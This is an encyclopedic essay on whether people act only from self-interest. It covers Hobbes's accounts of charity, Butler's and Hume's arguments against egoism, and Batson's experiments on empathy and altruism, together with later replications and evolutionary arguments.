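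Hobbes also compared life to a race in which the only goal is to be in front, and described charity as carrying along someone who is holding on to you. Carrying another runner would normally slow you down, so this description of charity fits badly with the goal of being in front. Hobbes admitted that the comparison did not hold in every respect.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes dropped the reference to one's own power and defined benevolence, good will and charity as the "Desire of good to another". He called this desire good nature when it extends to people in general. He listed it just before covetousness, the desire for riches, and did not reduce either desire to the other. On this definition, the uncle who pays the school fees can simply want his nephew to do well.

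### Was Hobbes an egoist?

Butler took the charity passage in the *Elements* as his example of the selfish theory. In a footnote to his first sermon on human nature, he imagined a learned author who examines himself to find what lies behind apparent good will, and concludes that it is "only the love of power, and delight in the exercise of it". This is a mostly fair account of the passage. But *Some Reflections on Hobbes, Butler, and Egoism*, a set of university course notes, distinguishes the view Butler describes from the one in *Leviathan*, where people seek power to protect themselves and their possessions. The view Butler describes also differs from the claim that people seek only their own welfare.

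Many later readers followed Butler. Leslie Stephen called Hobbes "the most thoroughgoing of egoists" in 1904, and treated the parental love described in the *Elements* as a modification of the desire for power. The University of Southampton's *Are We Selfish?* more cautiously introduces him as a possible psychological egoist. The passages that readers cite, most of which Slomp collects, do not all support the egoist reading.

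| Work | What Hobbes wrote | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| *The Elements of Law* (1640) | Charity consists in finding oneself able to help others as well as oneself | Egoism, with pleasure in one's own power as the motive |
| *On the Citizen* (1642) | People choose to meet because "either of mutual need or of the pursuit of glory" | Egoism with several selfish motives |
| *Anti-White* (about 1643) | "self-advantage being the proper and sufficient object of the will" | Strict egoism |
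| *Leviathan*, chapter 6 | Benevolence is "Desire of good to another" | People can care about others for their own sake |
| *Leviathan*, chapter 14 | "of the voluntary acts of every man, the object is some good to himself" | Egoism, or only a definition of "good" |
| *Leviathan*, chapter 15 | "no man giveth but with intention of good to himself" | Egoism |
| *Leviathan*, chapter 19 | Rulers mostly put the good of themselves, their families and their friends before the public's | Predominant egoism |
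| *Behemoth* (about 1668) | People are "never meditating anything but their particular interest" | Egoism, or predominant egoism |

Bernard Gert led the opposition to the egoist reading from 1967. He argued that Hobbes moved away from egoism as he grew older, that only the *Elements* justifies the egoist reading, and that his political theory never needed egoism. McNeilly likewise thought that Hobbes gave a clearly egoistic account of the passions in other works but not in *Leviathan*. The new definitions of pity and benevolence in *Leviathan* support them, but its sentence about gifts does not. *Behemoth*, which Hobbes wrote more than fifteen years later, does not support them either, although his subject there was people's ignorance of their duty to the public, not their treatment of their families.

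Part of the disagreement is about the word "egoism". Gert took psychological egoism to mean that people never act to benefit others, and it is easy to show that Hobbes did not believe that. But most egoists would also accept that people sometimes act to benefit others, since they claim only that people's ultimate motives are self-interested. Tom Sorell denied that Hobbes was an egoist in Gert's sense, but accepted that the label might fit him on a broad enough definition.

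Gert accepted that Hobbes was what he called a tautological egoist, someone who thinks people always act on their own desires, whatever those desires are for. The line from the fourteenth chapter of *Leviathan* can be read this way. Hobbes had already said that a man calls good whatever he desires, so "some good to himself" might just mean something he wants, which would make the claim trivially true.

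This reading does not work for the sentence about gifts. Hobbes argues there that people should be grateful because, if givers expect not to get the good they intended for themselves, there will be no benevolence, trust or mutual help. A man who gives his friend a coat only because he wants the friend to be warm gets what he wanted as soon as the friend puts it on, even if the friend never thanks him. Ingratitude disappoints only a giver who also wanted something in return, so Hobbes must have meant more than that givers do what they desire.

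Other passages count against strict egoism. John Rawls pointed out that Hobbes ranks conjugal affection second among the things people care about, after self-preservation and ahead of the means to a comfortable life. S. A. Lloyd points to people in Hobbes's writings whose moral or religious interests outweigh their fear of death. An egoist could say that a martyr expects a reward in heaven, but would need another explanation for someone who dies for a moral cause without expecting any reward.

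The egoist reading was once dominant, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* describes it as "currently widely rejected". Chung (2016), in *Psychological Egoism and Hobbes*, argues that Hobbes was not committed to any plausible version of egoism. Edwin Curley takes the more moderate view that Hobbes allowed for disinterested benevolence but considered it too uncommon for political theory to take much account of it. Slomp considers this view widespread, and it is close to Kavka's predominant egoism.

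Curley's reading fits *Leviathan* best. It makes sense of the definition of benevolence and of the favours that rulers do their families, and we need only suppose that Hobbes exaggerated when he wrote that "no man" gives without intending some good to himself. It fits the *Elements* much less well, because there he made the thought of one's own power part of the definition of charity.

Even if Hobbes was an egoist, he gave his readers little reason to become egoists themselves. In the introduction to *Leviathan*, he asks them to consider whether they find the same passions in themselves, and says that his doctrine "admitteth no other demonstration". A reader who finds that she wants her sister to recover, with no thought of herself, has as much evidence of this kind as Hobbes had. He also wrote that everyone has the same passions, such as desire and fear, but that people differ in what they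 desire and fear. Slomp notes that those who think he gave everyone the same motives tend to quote only the first half of this remark, and their opponents only the second.

Slomp explains Hobbes's ambivalence by saying that he did not need to settle the question. Hobbes was writing about how to keep the peace, and he thought people who love their friends can threaten it as much as people who love only themselves. An official who bends the rules for a deserving cousin does the same damage whether he acts from affection or expects a favour in return. On Slomp's account, a mean merchant who pays his taxes and obeys the law is a better citizen than this official, however generous the official may be.

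## Butler's distinction between self-love and particular desires

In *Sermon XI. Upon the Love of Our Neighbor*, Butler complained that people in the 1720s professed to care about their own interests more openly than earlier generations had. In response, he set out to show that loving one's neighbour conflicts with self-interest no more than wanting anything else does. This required him to explain what self-love is, and his explanation became the best-known reply to psychological egoism.

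### The argument

For Butler, self-love is the general desire for one's own happiness, and only creatures that can reflect on their own lives have it. Particular passions are desires for specific things, such as food, esteem, power, a friend's good or an enemy's harm. Butler called these things "external". Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, takes the word to mean anything except one's own pleasure, so that even sleep counts as external.

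With one step added that he left unstated, the argument runs as follows:

1. Self-love is the desire for one's own happiness, and someone who acts from it wants other things only as means to happiness.
2. Particular passions are desires for specific things other than one's own happiness.
3. Happiness consists in getting the things that one's particular passions are for.
4. So someone who had self-love and no particular passions could not be happy, and would have nothing to pursue for the sake of happiness.
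5. People are sometimes happy, and they do pursue things for the sake of happiness.
6. So people have particular passions, and self-love is not their only motive.

The argument depends most on the third premise. Wanting to be happy is different from being happy, just as wanting riches is different from having them. Suppose a man has a free Saturday and wants only to enjoy it. He could work in the garden, watch a cricket match or visit his sister, but his wish to enjoy the day won't help him choose unless he already likes some of these things better than others.

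To show that particular passions are not desires for pleasure, Butler compared eating food with swallowing a stone. He thought we enjoy the food and not the stone because we have an appetite only for food. The pleasure of eating therefore depends on the appetite, and he inferred that the appetite must be for the food itself.

Butler, in *Sermon I. Upon the Social Nature of Man*, also described two men with clearly different motives. One "rushes upon certain ruin" to satisfy a present desire, and nobody would call his motive self-love. The other does laborious work because he has been promised a great reward, without knowing what it will be. He can't be acting from hunger or ambition, since the reward might be neither food nor a title. He must be acting from a general wish to be better off.

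Most actions are harder to classify. A woman who runs for parliament may want the seat itself, the happiness she expects from it, or both. In the preface to *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel*, Butler admitted that we often cannot tell how much each motive contributed, even to our own actions, but he still thought the motives were distinct.

Butler also thought that too much self-love defeats itself. A person who constantly checks whether he is getting what is good for him will miss pleasures that other people notice, much as a parent's over-fondness can harm a child. He concluded that, even for selfish reasons, people ought to think about themselves less.

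### Ownership and pleasure

Butler answered the argument that all my desires are selfish because they are mine. If we called them all self-love, he thought, we would need new words to distinguish a man who calmly works out what is to his advantage from a man who ruins himself for friendship or revenge. In the preface, he suggested that people who insisted on the word "selfishness" could call the calm kind "cool" and the other "passionate". An egoist who accepts this suggestion can still call everyone selfish, but has conceded that people have motives other than the pursuit of their own happiness.

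Butler thought that writers he opposed had been led by their own arguments to overlook ordinary desires. In a dialogue by Cicero, the Epicurean Torquatus explains the desire for praise as a desire for safety. The French moralist La Rochefoucauld traced curiosity to interest or pride. Butler objected that people also want praise and knowledge for their own sake.

Egoists also point out that we feel pleased when we get what we want, and infer that the pleasure was what we wanted. On Butler's view, the pleasure depends on a prior desire for the thing itself. A woman whose candidate wins an election is delighted because she wanted him to win, and the result would not have pleased her if she had not cared about it.

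Tilley thinks this is the most valuable part of the stone argument. He considers a careful version of the egoist's inference, on which success usually brings pleasure because pleasure is all we ultimately want and we are good at predicting what will provide it. If Butler is right, we can explain many of these pleasures without assuming either. The woman's delight follows from her wanting the candidate to win, whatever her reason. So the fact that success is usually pleasant is not good evidence for hedonism.

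Tilley makes Butler's claim more modest. Only some pleasures depend on an earlier desire, since a cool breeze or a colourful sunset can please someone who had not wanted it beforehand. Happiness therefore can't consist entirely in satisfied passions. A person with self-love and no other desires might still enjoy the sunset, and might go out the next evening to look for another. So Butler's claim that such a person could have no happiness is too strong.

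### Ambition, revenge and benevolence

Butler imagined an objector who says that nobody ever saw any rivalry between self-love and the love of greatness, honour or power. On this view, ambition is one way people make themselves happy, and only the love of one's neighbour requires them to neglect their own interests. Many people still think this way, and call a ruthless politician self-interested without asking whether politics is good for him.

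Butler replied that wanting honour is no more a desire for one's own happiness than wanting a neighbour to be well. In both cases the person wants something other than his own happiness, and will be pleased to get it. People have knowingly ruined themselves both to destroy enemies and to save friends. If we call the person who saves a friend disinterested because he didn't act for his own happiness, we have to say the same of the avenger. Butler concluded that ambition, revenge and benevolence are "equally interested or disinterested", and he did not much mind which word people chose.

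It follows that we can't treat ambition as a form of self-interest just because it isn't kind. Suppose a man spends thirty years trying to become a cabinet minister, and loses his health and his marriage in the process. He may have believed that office would make him happy. Or he may have known for years that it would not, and wanted it anyway. In the second case, the pursuit of happiness does not explain what he did, even though he was not trying to help anyone.

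Butler thought that pride and revenge damage people's interests much more often than benevolence does. He also claimed that the worries and disappointments of ambition mostly outweigh its satisfactions, and that everyone knows this. Yet he observed that nearly everyone thinks happiness lies in riches, honours and sensual pleasure. An ambitious man's misery therefore doesn't by itself show that he wanted office for its own sake, because he could have mistakenly expected it to make him happy.

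Butler thought that someone who coveted riches with no regard to their use would be acting from a particular passion, which has as little to do with self-love as benevolence has. But he considered this a kind of madness, and thought that people usually want riches for the satisfaction they expect from them, which is self-love. The same distinction applies to power, which Butler listed among the external things that people pursue from passion but may also pursue from self-love. His argument allows for people who want power for its own sake, but it does not show how many there are.

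Butler then compared two men who work equally hard, one for honour and the other for the public good. He thought that they would enjoy success equally, but that the benevolent man would be better off if they failed, because knowing that he had tried to do good is itself some reward. The claim about failure seems doubtful as a general rule. A doctor who fails to save a child may suffer more than a candidate who loses an election, because she cared about the child.

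Butler thought people suppose that benevolence conflicts with self-interest because they confuse happiness with property. If I give away ten pounds, I have ten pounds less. But I can enjoy the sunshine as much when other people enjoy it too, and many rich people could give away money they will never use without enjoying life any less. Being first is different from enjoying sunshine, since one person can come first only if the others don't.

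Butler's use of "external" also obscures an important difference between ambition and benevolence. A man who wants to be prime minister wants *himself* to be prime minister, whereas a man's desire for his friend to recover need not be about himself. A pluralistic egoist can therefore accept that ambition is not a desire for happiness and still maintain that all our ultimate motives concern ourselves. Revenge is harder for the pluralist to accommodate, because an avenger who would be just as satisfied if his enemy were harmed by accident does not seem to want anything for himself.

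In a note to the preface, Butler denied that people are wholly governed by self-love, the love of power and sensual appetites. He said that people who act on these motives are also frequently moved by friendship, compassion and gratitude. If true, this would refute pluralistic egoism, but Butler presented it as an observation about people, and it does not follow from the example of the stone.

Butler did not think a motive was good just because it was disinterested. He wrote that the worst depravity we can imagine is disinterested cruelty. He also thought the most hard-hearted people were those who had abandoned themselves to pleasure, and he refused to call them self-interested when they knew they were ruining themselves and everyone who depended on them.

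### Against Hobbes on charity

Hobbes described charity as a person's pleasure in finding that he has the power to help others as well as himself. Butler thought anyone who heard this account would suppose that Hobbes had used the wrong word and was describing ambition.

According to *Some Reflections on Hobbes and Butler* (2012), a university course handout, the passage contains five separate arguments. The weakest is that we have different words for good will and the love of power. This argument is weak on its own, since people had different words for lightning and electricity before they learned that lightning is electrical.

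People often wish for good things they know they cannot provide, and are glad when somebody else provides them. A man whose friend is seriously ill may be overjoyed when a surgeon he has never met cures her. He had no power over her illness, so delight in his own power cannot explain his joy.

Butler also argued that love of power cannot explain why we prefer to help one person over another. For example, an uncle may pay for his nephew's education but not a stranger's. A person who cared only about his own power would favor one of them only if helping that one displayed more power. An egoist could say that the uncle expects more gratitude from his nephew, but this replaces Hobbes's explanation, love of power, with a different one.

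Butler's last objection is that Hobbes's account makes charity and cruelty the same motive. A landlord can show his power over a tenant by forgiving the rent or by evicting her. If good will were only delight in power, a landlord with no reason to fear the law or his neighbours' opinion would be as happy to do one as the other, because he would not care whether the tenant benefited or suffered.

Hobbes could answer that helping often takes more power than harming. It is harder to cure a patient than to poison one, so a cure is better evidence of a doctor's abilities. But forgiving the rent takes no more power than evicting the tenant, so Hobbes's account does not explain why some landlords would hate to evict.

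These objections count against the claim that good will is nothing but love of power. Butler did not deny that much apparent good will is really ambition. He was willing to suppose that some delight in superiority always accompanies benevolence, but he thought the two would still be separate motives. He added that love of power explains good will as a whole no better than hunger does.

### Whether particular desires come from a desire for pleasure

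Butler's argument against hedonism is less successful. The philosopher Elliott Sober objects that Butler's premises are about what people want, while hedonism is a theory about why they want it. Even if we had to desire external things before we could get pleasure, Sober (1992) argues, nothing would follow about why we desire them. He later made the same objection with the biologist David Sloan Wilson.

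Suppose that a boy has no interest in chess. His sister tells him that he would enjoy it, so he joins a club and soon wants to win. When he wins he is pleased, and as Butler would expect, he would not have been pleased if he had not wanted to win. But he came to want to win because he expected to enjoy himself, which means that the *expectation* of pleasure came before the desire. Butler's premise is about the pleasure itself, which came after the desire, so it does not rule out the possibility that every desire begins with such an expectation.

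The Scottish judge Lord Kames had tried to close this gap in 1751. On Tilley's reconstruction, Kames argued that if a good deed will please me only if I want to do it, I cannot expect it to please me until I want to do it. Tilley replies that I might expect to enjoy something I don't yet want because someone I trust has told me I will, as the boy's sister told him, or because it resembles things I have enjoyed before.

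Sober's objection shows that Butler has not proved hedonism false, but it gives us no reason to think hedonism true. Whether the boy is now a counterexample depends on whether he would still want to win if he learned that winning would give him no pleasure. If he would, he now wants victory for its own sake, however the desire began. His enjoyment of winning would not prove this, because people also enjoy getting things that they want only as means. A plumber may be delighted when a cheque arrives, although she wants it only for what it will buy.

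Some philosophers defend Butler by saying that he was arguing against a cruder view, on which every desire is a desire for pleasure. On this view, someone who seems to want a new watch wants only the pleasure of owning it. Tilley replies that anyone who held this view would also deny that hunger is a desire for food, and so would reject Butler's premise. He allows that the argument might still persuade someone undecided.

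Butler noticed a further gap in his argument. He wrote that without particular affections, self-love would have nothing to aim at except avoiding pain. He admitted that the Epicureans, who held that the absence of pain was the highest happiness, could consistently deny that we have any affections. A man with a headache can want it to stop without wanting anything else. So Butler's argument does not refute the egoist who says that Lincoln rescued the piglets to escape his own distress, or that the soldier jumped on the grenade to escape guilt.

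The egoist can also accept that we have particular desires and count their satisfaction as part of our welfare. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Butler would say that I benefit from playing hockey only because I want to play for its own sake, so I must want something other than my welfare. The egoist replies that getting to play is part of my welfare, because my welfare consists in satisfying desires like this one.

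This reply works for hockey, but the egoist can count only self-regarding desires, because counting every desire would make egoism true by definition. The egoist would still have to show that nobody wants a friend's recovery for its own sake. An egoist who gives this reply also abandons the claim that we want only happiness in the sense of enjoyment.

### Hume's version

Hume developed Butler's argument in the second appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. According to *Hume's Two Enquiries* (2020), Butler's arguments strengthened Hume's rejection of egoism and may have inspired it.

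Hume started from hunger and thirst, which make us seek food and drink before we have had any pleasure from them. Once we have enjoyed eating, we may also want to eat for the enjoyment. He called this later desire secondary and interested. A man who is full but orders a pudding because he remembers how good the last one was has the secondary desire without the primary one. Hume explained the desires for fame, power and revenge in the same way.

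Hume's account improves on Butler's by explaining how a person can want the same thing both for itself and for the pleasure it brings. Hume was also more careful about what life would be like with only self-love. He said that we would feel "few and slender pains or pleasures", which allows for some pleasure, such as that of watching a sunset.

Hume argued that egoism was the less simple theory. Benevolence needs no special explanation if it is one more primary desire, like hunger or ambition, whereas an egoist needs a complicated account of how the wish to please ourselves comes to look like concern for someone else. A hedonist would say that Hume has assumed what he needed to prove, since hedonists think ambition also comes from the desire for pleasure.

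Hume also distrusted hidden explanations of feelings. The true cause of something in physics is often far from obvious, but he thought the obvious cause of a passion is usually the right one, because subtle reasoning has little power to move us. He compared explaining strong feelings by obscure calculations of interest to supposing that the tiny wheels of a watch could pull a loaded wagon. He accepted that people deceive themselves. A man who has lost a friend who was also his patron may flatter himself that his grief is entirely unselfish. But if the friend had instead depended on him, the man would have lost no advantage that could explain his grief.

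However, hidden motives need not involve subtle reasoning. The dread of guilt that a strict upbringing can leave behind involves none. Hume's argument works much better against egoists who say that people unconsciously calculate their advantage than against those who say that people help to get rid of a bad feeling.

The same is true of his most moving example, in which a mother ruins her health nursing a sick child and then dies of grief when the child dies, although the death has freed her from the work. Her grief makes it very hard to believe that she was looking after her own interests in any ordinary sense. A hedonist could still say that she nursed the child to relieve her own anxiety, which the death turned into something worse. But her anxiety, like Lincoln's about the sow, is easier to understand if she cared about the child.

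### How much of Butler's conclusion survives

If anyone has ever knowingly ruined himself for friendship or revenge, as seems very likely, Butler is right that people do not always pursue their own long-term happiness. But such a person could still be seeking momentary pleasure, like someone who takes another drink knowing it will harm him. To refute hedonism, we would need a case in which the person expected neither pleasure nor relief, or would have acted the same way without that expectation.

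Butler's claim that ambition and benevolence are on a par also holds, if we read it as a claim about happiness. If a kind act must be selfish because the desire was the agent's own, or because succeeding was pleasant, then so must every act of ambition or spite, and the argument gives no reason to think kindness is especially selfish. But parity doesn't establish that either motive is ultimate, since a thoroughgoing hedonist also treats them alike, by deriving both from the desire for pleasure.

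Near the end of Sermon XI, Butler allowed that when we sit down "in a cool hour", we cannot justify any pursuit to ourselves until we are convinced that it will make us happy, or at least not make us unhappy. This can make him sound like an egoist, but his claim is about what we can justify on reflection. A woman might want to be sure that adopting a child would not make her miserable, and still adopt him for his sake.

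Butler held that the existence of good will is a question of fact, which reasoning alone cannot prove. He thought we could settle it by looking into ourselves, listening to what other people report, and comparing how people act in different circumstances. He thought that enough comparisons would show for certain which motives an action did not come from, and make it highly probable which ones it did. If a man keeps visiting his rich aunt every week after she has willed all her money to charity, he is not visiting her for the inheritance. He might still be afraid of feeling guilty if he stopped, and it would take a different comparison to find that out.

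## Evidence on whether people help for another's sake

Butler thought we could find out what motivates people by comparing how they act in different circumstances. The American social psychologist Daniel Batson spent four decades making such comparisons in the laboratory. Psychologists had long taken egoism for granted, as Batson and Shaw wrote in *Evidence for Altruism* (1991).

Batson's rival view, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that people who feel empathy for someone in need come to want that person to be better off for the person's own sake. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings directed at the other person, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, and distinguishes these from personal distress, which includes alarm and anxiety. A passenger who sees a man collapse on a train may feel both.

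People who feel more empathy tend to help more, but an egoist can accept this. Perhaps empathy is unpleasant and people help to make it stop. Perhaps empathy leads them to expect more blame or guilt if they refuse, or more praise and a warmer glow if they help.

In each of these explanations, the helper wants some benefit for herself, so Batson tested them by giving people an easier way to get that benefit. Someone who helps only to stop feeling upset should stop helping if she can feel better by leaving. But if she wants the other person to be better off, leaving won't achieve that.

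### Elaine and the electric shocks

In an experiment that Batson and four colleagues published in 1981, students watched a young woman called Elaine try to do a task while receiving electric shocks at random intervals. The students thought they were watching her on closed-circuit television, but they were watching a recording, and Elaine was working with the experimenters. After the second trial, Elaine said that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to mild shocks. The assistant giving the shocks suggested that the student might take her place, and the experimenter asked whether the student was willing.

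Earlier work by Dennis Krebs suggested that people feel more empathy for those who resemble them, so the experimenters varied how similar Elaine seemed to each student. They showed the students a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. They had collected the students' own answers some weeks earlier, so they could make hers very similar to some students' answers and very different from others'. They also varied how easily the students could escape. They told some students that if they refused to help they would have to watch eight more trials, and told others that they could leave.

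The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out what each side should expect.

| Empathy for Elaine | If the student refuses | If students only want to end their own distress | If empathy makes them want Elaine to be better off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Free to go | Less helping | Less helping |
| Low | Must keep watching | More helping | More helping |
| High | Free to go | Less helping | More helping |
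| High | Must keep watching | More helping | More helping |

Both sides agree about the students with little empathy, because watching someone suffer can upset even people who don't feel for her. They disagree only about the students who felt for Elaine and were free to leave. Those students were still willing to take the shocks in her place, as Batson had predicted.

Batson and his colleagues ran six experiments of this type, using two ways of making escape easy and two kinds of need. All but one fit the pattern. In the exception, they told students that the shocks they would have to take were "clearly painful but not harmful", the highest of four levels. Even students who reported a good deal of empathy then behaved as an egoist would expect. This is compatible with altruism, since someone can want Elaine to be spared and want even more to avoid severe pain. Batson had expected this result,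 so he didn't invent the explanation afterwards to save his theory. Still, the result suggests that the altruistic motive, if there is one, was not very strong.

### Blame, guilt and self-reward

Jim Fultz, Batson and three colleagues (1986) tested whether people help because they fear what others will think of them. Students read notes from "Janet Arnold", a lonely first-year student from another state who hoped to find a friend. The experimenters asked some students to imagine how Janet felt, and others to stay objective and focus on how she got her message across. The students then received an unexpected invitation to get to know Janet, and those who accepted said how much time they would spend with her over the next month.

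For some students, the exchange was secret. The notes came in a sealed envelope that nobody else would open, the students' replies went back in another, and Janet would never learn that anyone had asked them. Other students knew that the experimenter would read the notes and that Janet would hear of a refusal. Students with more empathy offered more help in both conditions. If empathy led people to help only because they feared disapproval, empathy should have made little difference when the exchange was secret.

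This does not rule out guilt, which people can feel when nobody else knows what they did. Batson tested for guilt by letting some people believe that few others had volunteered, which should have made them feel less guilty about refusing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people with high empathy still helped just as much. The result counts against the idea that people like the soldier on the grenade always act to avoid future guilt, though a student's guilt about refusing a stranger is milder than his would have been. An egoist could reply that the need would have seemed greater if few others had volunteered, so the students might have expected to feel just as guilty if they refused.

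Batson tested the self-reward explanation, that people help for the satisfaction of having helped, by looking at their moods. If it is right, people should be pleased when they help and disappointed when somebody else helps first. But the moods of people with high empathy depended on whether help was still needed, not on whether they had given it. They resembled Butler's man who is overjoyed when a surgeon he has never met cures his friend. The finding also counts against a pluralistic egoist who thinks that people help because they enjoy the power to do so.

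A hedonist could still say that they were relieved to have the problem off their minds, but this is the explanation that Batson tested with Elaine.

### Whether leaving would have ended the distress

The experiment with Elaine works only if the students expected to feel better once they left. Martin Hoffman and Harvey Hornstein suggested in 1991 that this might be true only of students with little empathy. If your mother were in terrible pain, you would not expect to forget about it by going home. Students who felt for Elaine may likewise have expected to keep thinking about her after they left. Helping would then have been their only way to get relief, so the egoist would also predict that they would help whether or not they could leave.

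Lincoln gave the same explanation for rescuing the piglets. In 2009, Eric Stocks and two colleagues tested this kind of explanation by varying how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. People who felt more empathy still helped more when they expected to forget easily, so fear of being haunted by the memory does not seem to explain much of the helping in cases like Elaine's.

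Nobody could run this experiment with the participants' own mothers, because no participant would believe that they were about to forget their mother's pain. An egoist could therefore accept the result for strangers and maintain that we help our families only to relieve our own distress. But it would be strange if we were altruistic towards people we have just met and not towards those we love.

### Sadness and oneness

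The social psychologist Robert Cialdini proposed that empathy with someone who is suffering makes us sad, and that we help to cheer ourselves up. The Elaine experiment does not rule this out, because leaving the room does not necessarily cheer up a sad person. If Cialdini is right, though, anything else that cheers people up should be a substitute for helping.

An experiment by John Dovidio and two colleagues in 1990 counts against a simple version of Cialdini's idea that people help to relieve their own sadness. They asked people to take the perspective of a young woman while focusing on one of two different problems she had. Those who felt empathy were more willing to help her, but only with the problem they had been thinking about. If they had merely wanted the pleasure of doing a good deed, helping with either problem would have satisfied them. Cialdini could answer that the best cure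 for sadness is to remove its cause, but this makes his explanation harder to distinguish from altruism.

In 1997, Cialdini and four colleagues proposed instead that we help people with whom we feel at one. They measured this feeling by showing people seven pairs of circles, each overlapping more than the last, and asking which pair best represented their relationship with the person in need. They also asked how far people would use the word "we" to describe the relationship. In three studies, they found that these answers accounted for helping and that empathy had no separate effect.

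Some psychologists have concluded that when we help others we are really helping ourselves, because we no longer distinguish ourselves from them. The eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson imagined an egoist making a similar argument, that we love only our own likeness in our children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that self-interest depends on being the same person, not on being alike. If Sophia saves at thirty so that she will be comfortable at seventy, she is looking after herself, because she will be the same person then, however much she has changed. A woman who chooses two heavily overlapping circles to represent her marriage does not believe that she and her husband are the same person in this sense. A student who thought she was Elaine would see no point in offering to take Elaine's place.

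Even without the idea of merged selves, Cialdini could be right that a sense of "we" matters more than empathy. Batson and his colleagues thought his studies had methodological faults, and in two experiments designed to avoid those faults, they found that empathy did contribute to helping. But even if Cialdini's claim were true, it would not establish egoism. A villager may help a neighbour because she is "one of us" and still want her to be well for her own sake.

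### Combinations of motives

Batson concluded in 2011 that no known egoistic explanation, "or any combination of them", could account for the evidence. His claim about combinations is less secure than his claims about single motives, because each experiment removed one benefit and left others. No one could blame a student who answered Janet in secret, but the student could still feel guilty. A student who had an excuse not to feel guilty might still have wanted the satisfaction of helping.

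If some students helped to avoid blame and others to avoid guilt, removing the risk of blame should have reduced helping at least a little, but an experiment with few participants could easily miss a small drop. If each student had several selfish motives, and any one was enough to make them help, removing one might have made no difference. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to remove all the selfish benefits of helping at the same time.

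The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that sealed envelopes also don't rule out fear of divine punishment. Many people believe that God knows what they do and punishes those who fail to help, and they may think punishment more likely when they have felt the other person's need. We could test this by running the experiment separately with believers and atheists. If atheists who felt for Janet were just as willing to help her in secret, fear of divine punishment could not be the whole explanation.

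### Whether the findings have held up

Many of these experiments had few participants, and psychologists have since found that many small experiments give different results when repeated. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues tested the link between empathy and helping in an online study of 680 people, with plans registered in advance, and called their results "unambiguously supportive". But egoists can accept this link, so confirming it does not show that people help for another's sake.

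A larger, preregistered replication of the Janet experiment is more relevant to the dispute. McCauley, McCullough and McAuliffe, who judged that the original had too few participants, reported it in a 2022 preprint, *Does Empathy Promote Helping by Activating Altruistic Motivation or Concern About Social Evaluation?* People volunteered about as often when their answer was secret as when it was not, so there was again no sign that they helped from fear of disapproval. But those asked to imagine Janet's feelings did not volunteer significantly more often than those who had tried to stay objective.

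That second result matters because random assignment lets an experimenter conclude that empathy caused the helping. McCauley and colleagues did find that people who reported more empathic concern helped more, but those people may have differed from others in many ways, such as being more conscientious or having more free time to spend with Janet. The replication therefore weakens Batson's case but does little to support egoism, since it also found no support for the egoistic explanation it tested.

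Comparing people told to imagine someone's feelings with people told to stay objective does not show which instruction made the difference (McCullough, 2019, *Empathy*). Imagining might raise empathy above its usual level, or staying objective might lower it. Experimenters need a third group who receive no instruction to find out, and *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?* (McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane, 2020) reviewed the experiments with this question in mind. Batson's argument needs only a difference in empathy between the groups, whichever instruction produces it. But if people feel empathy unless they try not to, the students who imagined Janet's feelings are a better guide than those who stayed objective to how people ordinarily react to a stranger's troubles.

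### Young children

Warneken and Tomasello found that children of about eighteen months will cross a room to pick up a clothes peg that an adult has dropped. They do so without a reward, with no parent present, and even when they have to leave a new toy. There is some evidence that rewarding children for helping makes them less inclined to help later, which would be surprising if they had been helping for the rewards.

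These studies do not exclude selfish motives as carefully as Batson's do. The children may have received smiles for helping at home and may want more. However, children seem to begin managing their reputations in sophisticated ways only when they are older. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2009), Batson said that much of the helping by young children and other primates probably did not come from empathy. He left open whether it was altruistic for some other reason, since he had never claimed that empathy was the only source of altruism.

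### The argument from parental care

Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that natural selection is likely to have made parents altruistic. Suppose that a baby wakes up hungry in the middle of the night. If his mother cares ultimately only about her own pleasure and pain, several things have to happen before she feeds him:

1. She notices that he is distressed.
2. This belief causes her pain.
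3. The pain is bad enough for her to want to get rid of it.
4. She believes that feeding him is the best way to do so.

An altruistic mother who notices that her baby is distressed wants him to be well, so she has a reason to feed him whether or not she feels any pain herself. A selfish mother feeds him only to relieve her own pain at his distress, and this motive can fail in more ways. Even an injury to one's own body does not always hurt, so the thought of a baby's distress will not always hurt either. When it does hurt, she might cover her ears with a pillow instead of feeding him. Sober and Wilson concluded that, because babies depend on their parents to survive, natural selection would favour parents who cared about their children directly, whether or not they also had the selfish motive.

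Stich, Doris and Roedder raised several objections, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. Natural selection does not always provide a backup; people have only one liver, for example. It also often works through feelings. We often run from danger because we are afraid, and the belief that there is danger need not move us directly. Fear usually protects us well enough, and a parent's pain at a child's distress might protect the child well enough too.

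An altruistic desire may also be too weak to outweigh other desires. Suppose the selfish mother's motive fails on five nights in a hundred and gets her up on the other ninety-five. The altruistic mother wants her baby to be well every night, but on twenty nights her desire to sleep is stronger. The selfish mother then feeds her baby more often, although there are more ways for her motive to fail. Sober and Wilson's argument depends on how strong the two motives are, and without an estimate of this we cannot say which kind of mother natural selection would have favoured.

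Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that parents care about their own children. That would refute psychological egoism, but it would leave open whether anyone cares about a stranger like Elaine.

### What the evidence leaves open

Even if Batson has refuted every plausible form of egoism, his students may not have been altruists. A student might have befriended Janet because she believed people ought to help the lonely, and ultimately wanted only to do what she ought to do. Batson called this kind of motive principlism, and admitted there was no clear evidence for or against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people may want to comply with all sorts of social norms for their own sake, and that defenders of altruism have not begun to rule this out.

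However, a general duty to help people in need would apply to Elaine whether or not she shared the student's interests, so it is hard to see how duty alone could explain why students who could easily leave were more willing to help her when she resembled them. A defender of the norm explanation would have to suppose that the students were following a more partial rule, such as looking after people like themselves.

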